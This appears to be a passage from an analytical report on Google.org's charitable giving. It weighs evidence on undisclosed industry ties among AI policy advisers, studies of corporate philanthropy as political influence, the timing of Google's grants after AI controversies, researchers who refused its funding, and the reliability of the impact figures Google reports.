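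In February 2024, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, invited 22 academics to a private roundtable on AI, promising more objectivity than technology companies could offer. *Working the Refs*, a 2024 report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, identifies 15 of them as having ties to large technology companies that Khanna did not disclose.

Those ties vary widely. Fei-Fei Li had been chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, while Andrew Selbst had held a fellowship at an institute that began with gifts from Microsoft. Four of the 15 have listed ties only to Microsoft or Meta. Sarah Myers West is included because the AI Now Institute, which she co-directs, started with money from Google and Microsoft, though it later stopped taking such funding and grew more critical of the industry. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who had received $690,000 from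 Microsoft, replied that the gift carried no obligations.

One of the connections is through CNAS, a Digital Futures grantee, where Markus Anderljung, who works on AI governance, is an adjunct fellow. He told the watchdog that CNAS doesn't pay him, and he pointed to its policy of keeping "full control over any content" that donors support. Khanna would have struggled to assemble a group of AI experts with no links to industry. The watchdog didn't report what the academics told Khanna, so its list can't show whether the links affected their advice.

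### What larger studies of corporate giving have found

Individual cases can't show how often gifts affect policy, but in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, the economists Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns across 324 foundations attached to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. They recorded which issues each company lobbied on and which members of Congress sat on the committees that handled those issues. When a legislator's committee work became more relevant to a company, its foundation gave more to charities in that legislator's district. They compared the same foundation and district over time, so a company's long-standing tendency to give in a particular place can't explain the result. They also found that a charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant as a similar charity without one.

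To estimate how much of this giving was political, they compared it with campaign donations from the companies' political action committees. For each 1% increase in the overlap between a company's issues and a legislator's committees, campaign donations rose by about 0.637% and charitable giving by about 0.040%. If campaign donations are entirely political, the political share of charitable giving is 0.040 ÷ 0.637, or 6.3%.

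That share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what the political action committees gave to candidates. The calculation assumes that a committee seat increases the usefulness of charity and campaign money equally. If it increases the usefulness of campaign money by twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6%. Even then, most corporate charity would have no political motive of this kind.

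The method relies on foundations' public tax returns, so outsiders can't apply it to Google.org's grants.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the charge against the Digital Futures Fund. It examined what nonprofits tell regulators after a company funds them. American agencies must publish most draft rules and invite public comments. The study found that, from 2003 to 2016, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the preceding year. Their two comments were also more alike than other pairs of comments on the same rule. When a recent grantee had commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment.

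Nonprofits may be changing what they say in return for money, or companies may be funding the advocacy of groups that already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues note that a given nonprofit's comments were closest to a given company's just after the company donated to it. If companies were only funding groups that already agreed with them, they would have to spot each new point of agreement as it arose, which is possible but demanding. Bertrand and colleagues add that a regulator can be misled even if no nonprofit changes its position, because an official who doesn't know about the grant may mistake two connected comments for independent agreement.

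This weakens Google's usual defence. Its grantees may think for themselves, and Crane's example suggests some scholars would side with Google unpaid, but policymakers still need to know who paid. The Digital Futures Fund's grants are easier to trace than those in the study, but the announcements are incomplete, because Johnson named only "a few" of the 2026 grantees.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader charge, listing 27 mechanisms in five categories by which AI companies can bend regulation to their own interests. Funding research and education is one mechanism, and sponsoring events is another. The paper counts 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, but says it does not measure the extent of capture.

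The counts partly reflect the choice of articles. Of the 100 articles, researchers had already collected 25 as relevant to the subject, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of major AI summits and negotiations. Labelling the articles also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each one, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and none in common for 35.

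Birhane and colleagues list research funding as a mechanism of capture, which assumes much of what Google disputes. They presented their paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that they name as one of those sponsored by large technology companies. Sponsorship evidently doesn't keep such criticism out, though it may still affect what other researchers choose to study.

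### How to test the Digital Futures Fund

None of these studies examined what the fund's grantees have written about AI. A direct test would check whether each of their publications names Google.org as a funder and whether the recommendations match what Google asks of governments. Agreement alone would be weak evidence of influence. R Street favoured light regulation long before the fund existed, so a paper from it against new AI rules would not show that the grant had changed its position. Comparing a group's position after the grant with its earlier work, or with the work of similar groups that Google doesn't fund, would be more informative.

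American Compass, a conservative think tank that has criticised large technology companies, would be the best subject for a before-and-after comparison. Google announced its grant only in April 2026, so there is plenty of earlier work to compare. If American Compass keeps arguing for tighter control of those companies and tells readers about the grant, Google will have evidence for its claim of independence. Critics should worry most that a think tank will keep its position on Google but write about the company less often, which is harder to detect than a change of position.

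## Does the giving repair Google's reputation, and what good does it do?

Critics also suspect that Google uses charitable AI projects as favourable publicity to offset criticism of its other AI work. Even if they are right, the grants may still help farmers or refugees.

### AI controversies and AI grants

The suspicion fits a series of events that began in 2018. That spring, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's AI to help analyse drone footage. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons. In October it opened the AI Impact Challenge.

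In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Fortune (2019) reported that they cited her opposition to a bill against discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, declined his seat. Google dissolved the council in April, just over a week after announcing it, and named the winners of the AI Impact Challenge in May.

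Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Within two days, more than 1,400 people had signed a letter supporting her, nearly 600 of them Google staff, according to Fortune (2020). Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, the following February, citing breaches of its code of conduct.

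In September 2022 Google committed $25 million to help nonprofits use AI to advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health and the environment. Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, discussed the announcement alongside Google's efforts to repair its image. James Manyika, the executive who presented the project, told him that Gebru's departure was "unfortunate" and that Google could perhaps have handled it differently. In February 2025 Manyika co-wrote the post in which Google introduced new AI principles without the weapons pledge.

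The dates of these events can't show why Google gave the money, even though the events look like a pattern. Applications for the AI Impact Challenge had closed before Google announced the ethics council, so the May 2019 awards were not a response to the council's collapse. Google timed the 2022 commitment to coincide with the opening of the UN General Assembly, and it had been helping nonprofits with the UN's goals since 2018.

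Google also announces grants so often that one will follow almost any controversy. In *Impact Report 2025*, it counts 46 Impact Challenges since the first in 2013, or about one every three months on average. A better test would compare Google's giving after controversies with its giving in quiet periods, or use internal documents that explain the timing.

Some of the money is hard to explain as public relations. Google puts its employees' personal donations and the company's matching gifts at nearly $2.5 billion, about two-fifths of the cash giving it reports. Employees give to causes they care about, so Google has less control over where this money goes than over a grant programme.

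### Researchers who refused Google's money

The reaction to Gebru's departure is better evidence about Google's reputation than the dates are, because some researchers turned down Google's money. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google Research Scholar award in November 2020, when he thought Google was building a very strong ethics team. Google offered him $60,000 in March 2021, and he declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a syndicated CNN report. His department had enough funding for him to do without the award, and he acknowledged that many researchers couldn't afford to turn one down.

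Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept funding from a company that treated its employees in this way. The FAccT conference, to which Gebru had submitted the disputed paper, paused Google's sponsorship. An organiser told Times Higher Education that this was "in the best interests of the community" and that Google could be considered again the next year on equal terms. Gebru had helped to found FAccT, but the organisers said she took no part in the decision. VentureBeat noted that the pause didn't necessarily end the conference's ties to Google, because another sponsor, the AI laboratory DeepMind, was also a Google company.

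In May 2021 three groups that support under-represented researchers ended their sponsorship by Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) wrote that they could not reconcile Google's actions with their missions until it addressed the harm it had done to "both inclusion and critical research". Gebru had co-founded Black in AI (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The sums were small, with Queer in AI receiving $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 over the previous year (The Next Web, *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment*, 2021). None of the three had rejected a corporate sponsor before.

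Google's spokesperson told CNN that the company had made more than 6,500 academic and research grants over 15 years and that Stark was the first person to refuse one. But most of those grants predate Gebru's departure, so the figure is weak evidence of how researchers reacted to it. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing leading research, including on responsible AI. He didn't mention charitable grants in that answer.

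The refusals suggest that Google cannot easily restore its reputation with money. Stark had admired Google for its ethics team, and a $60,000 award did not make up for what happened to the team's leaders. But AI researchers follow the company closely, while members of the public who hear about flood warnings or crop advice may never have heard of Gebru. Neither Kahn nor the researchers who refused the money tested whether such projects improve the public's opinion of Google.

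None of the refused money clearly came from Google.org. Stark's award belonged to a Google research programme, the three groups named their sponsor as Google Research, and the reports on FAccT mention only Google. Separating Google.org's money from the rest of Google's would be harder today, because Google.org now takes credit for more than $900 million in academic research funding. Its 16,000 awards far exceed the 6,500 grants that Google counted in 2021, so either Google made awards much faster over the next four years or it now counts more kinds of award. Google.org also pays for the 2026 PhD fellowships that Yeh announced, so a student who refused one would be refusing Google.org's money.

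### The groups Google removed from its list

In early 2025, four years after the three groups cut ties with Google, the company removed many diversity organisations from a public list of groups it funds. President Trump had just begun rolling back diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in the federal government. Tech Transparency Project's *Google’s Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) reports that Google removed 214 groups from the list and added 101. The watchdog classed 58 of the removed groups and 15 of the new ones as DEI-related.

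This is the government affairs team's list, so the removals are not evidence that Google.org cut grants. The watchdog also acknowledges it can't tell whether Google stopped funding the groups or only stopped listing them.

Its definition of a DEI group was broad, based on mission statements containing words such as "diversity" and "equity", but also "race", "activism" and "women". The National Network to End Domestic Violence therefore counts as one. Google told the broadcaster CNBC that it had given the network $75,000 in 2024, but didn't explain the network's removal from the list. Chambers of commerce, universities and technology policy groups disappeared from the list too.

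Even so, the watchdog found that the number of DEI groups on the list fell by more than half. Google removed 58 and added 15, so the old list had at most 85 of these groups, and Google removed at least two-thirds of them.

Google told CNBC that it funds groups "from across the political spectrum" that support pro-innovation policies, and that the groups change each year according to where its contributions will have the most impact. This plausibly describes a lobbying budget, but it doesn't contradict the critics, because if "impact" means influence in Washington, a new president changes which groups are worth funding. To extend the criticism to Google.org, someone would need to compare its grantees before and after 2025.

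### What the grants have achieved

Google.org's leaders describe the giving as a duty. "Across the world we want to make sure we're a responsible citizen," Jacquelline Fuller, who then led Google.org, told the Associated Press in an interview published as Techlife News' *GOOGLE'S DO GOOD ARM TRIES TO MAKE UP FOR EVERYTHING ELSE* (2019). She wouldn't discuss particular privacy controversies, but said she shared wider worries about technology, including online hate speech and AI's effects on jobs and warfare. Manyika went further, telling Kahn that people dwell on the dangers of AI without asking "are we actually helping people?"

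On this view, results matter more than motives. A farmer who loses less of a crop to pests is better off whether Google wanted to help or to look good. Motives still matter for the future, because a company that gives to improve its reputation may drop a cause that becomes unpopular. Good results also don't settle objections to Google's other activities. An app for cotton farmers has no bearing on whether Google should build AI for weapons. But if the benefits are real, critics who would prefer Google to stop giving have to consider what people would lose.

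CottonAce, an app for farmers, is one of the most impressive examples in *Impact Report 2025*. The Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI, a winner of the first AI Impact Challenge, developed it with $2 million from Google.org and nine Google employees who worked on it full time for six months. Farmers photograph the pests they find, and the app counts them and advises when to spray. Google reports that farmers' profits have risen by 20% and their pesticide use has fallen by 25% since the app's release.

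Google doesn't state beside these figures who measured them or which farmers it compared. The comparison matters for profits. Suppose a farmer spends $700 growing cotton and sells it for $1,000, making $300. If the price of cotton rises by 6%, the profit rises by $60, or 20%, with no help from an app. Comparing users with similar farmers who didn't have the app in the same season would remove this effect, especially if researchers chose at random who received the app.

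Google's story about one farmer, Jairam, is even harder to interpret. Infestations had cut his yield by over 30%, and his production rose by over 40% after he got the app and pheromone traps. A harvest that falls by 30% and then grows by 40% is 98% of its original size, so he may only have recovered his earlier yield. That would still be valuable to him, but outbreaks can also ease on their own, so the app and traps may not have caused the recovery.

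The Indian government's adoption of the technology is more persuasive. The government has built CottonAce's models into its national pest-tracking system, and the technology is now being extended to ten more crops, including rice and wheat. This shows that officials outside Google thought the models were worth using, though it doesn't confirm the 20% figure.

Google employees also helped to develop CiviForm, software that simplifies applications for public services. North Carolina and Arkansas have deployed it, and Google reports that it cut residents' application time by 90%. This claim should be easier to check than one about farm profits, because the new application times can be compared with those for the old forms. But Google does not say who evaluated the saving, how many residents were included or which forms were compared. A saving that large would help applicants, but the number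 of additional families who received benefits they were entitled to would matter more, and Google does not report it.

Google gives a clearer comparison for Be Internet Awesome, its online safety course for children. Google says that children in Britain who took the lessons were twice as likely to show a better understanding of internet safety as children who hadn't. It doesn't give the underlying percentages, which could be 80% against 40% or 10% against 5%. Children who understand the risks may still behave much as they did before.

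The charity GiveDirectly used Google's flood forecasts in Kogi State, Nigeria, where it enrolled 30,000 people and sent cash to the most vulnerable households before the flooding peaked. Google reports that families bought food and medicine and moved their belongings to safety, but it gives no measured effect, and the pilots are still under way. Because cash helps poor families whenever it arrives, evaluators would have to compare people who received money before a flood with people who received the same amount afterwards to find out what the AI forecasts added.

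These projects are probably better than average, since Google picked them from a large pool. Its Impact Challenges alone have supported more than 550 organisations. For its grantees as a group, Google relies on their own reports. They say that AI cuts the time they need to reach their goals by over two-thirds on average, and their costs by half. The grantees know their own work best, but they have a reason to please a funder that might support them again.

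### Inside the partnerships

In *Big Tech to the Rescue?*, Henriksen (2024) studied how companies and a charity decide what to do together, which impact figures don't show. The charity was the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large refugee aid organisation that worked with Google, Microsoft, Accenture, Zendesk and Box. She interviewed 52 people at the IRC, its partners and related organisations between 2019 and 2022, and sat in on meetings.

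Both sides told her they were looking for a "sweet spot" where business and humanitarian interests met, but the IRC did most of the adjusting. When a company changed its strategy, IRC staff changed theirs in response. One employee said that to get money from technology companies, "you also have to want other things from them, like their technology".

At a meeting in Oakland in January 2020, local IRC staff listed what they needed, including phones, computers, bus tickets, bicycles and gift cards that refugees could spend as they chose. The technology companies preferred to send volunteers, and wanted them to use their professional skills. "You won't get 15 Googlers doing yard work," the IRC's partnership officer said, adding that Google was usually unwilling to travel but loved to host. The staff agreed to list volunteering opportunities, and the officer offered to pick out the donation requests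 most likely to appeal to technology companies.

Google reports 4.4 million hours of volunteering and unpaid expert help. The IRC's regional director said that companies' enthusiasm was almost more than her organisation could handle, because staff had to find suitable tasks and organise the visits. A Google engineer's time can be extremely useful to a charity, but some of the hours Google reports also take up charity staff's time.

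Google.org chooses its projects in a similar way. One of its employees told Henriksen that his team looked for areas where Google's products were already useful and asked whether nonprofits could extend the benefits. The employee thought the last thing Google wanted was for him to "just write a big check". Henriksen argues that Google thereby limits "social good" to what its technology can do. Fuller had told grant winners that machine learning "is not always the right answer". Google's review of applications to the AI Impact Challenge also points to a practical limit, since applicants working on crisis response, economic empowerment and equality were likely to lack the data that AI needs.

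The IRC had good reasons to accept these terms. Its public funding was falling, and it had worked with Google since 2012, well before the protests over Project Maven. In 2015 Google joined the IRC and another charity, Mercy Corps, to build a mobile site that told refugees arriving in Europe where to find medical care and shelter. With help from other technology companies, the IRC has since expanded the service to Greece and 14 other places.

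Henriksen studied the people who ran five partnerships that both sides already considered successful. She did not study whether refugees ended up better off. She found it difficult to show how the companies profited materially, but she did find direct evidence about reputation. A manager at one unnamed company told her that choosing the partnerships with the most impact also brought better media coverage and branding. If so, a company that wants good publicity has a reason to choose projects that work, or at least appear to.
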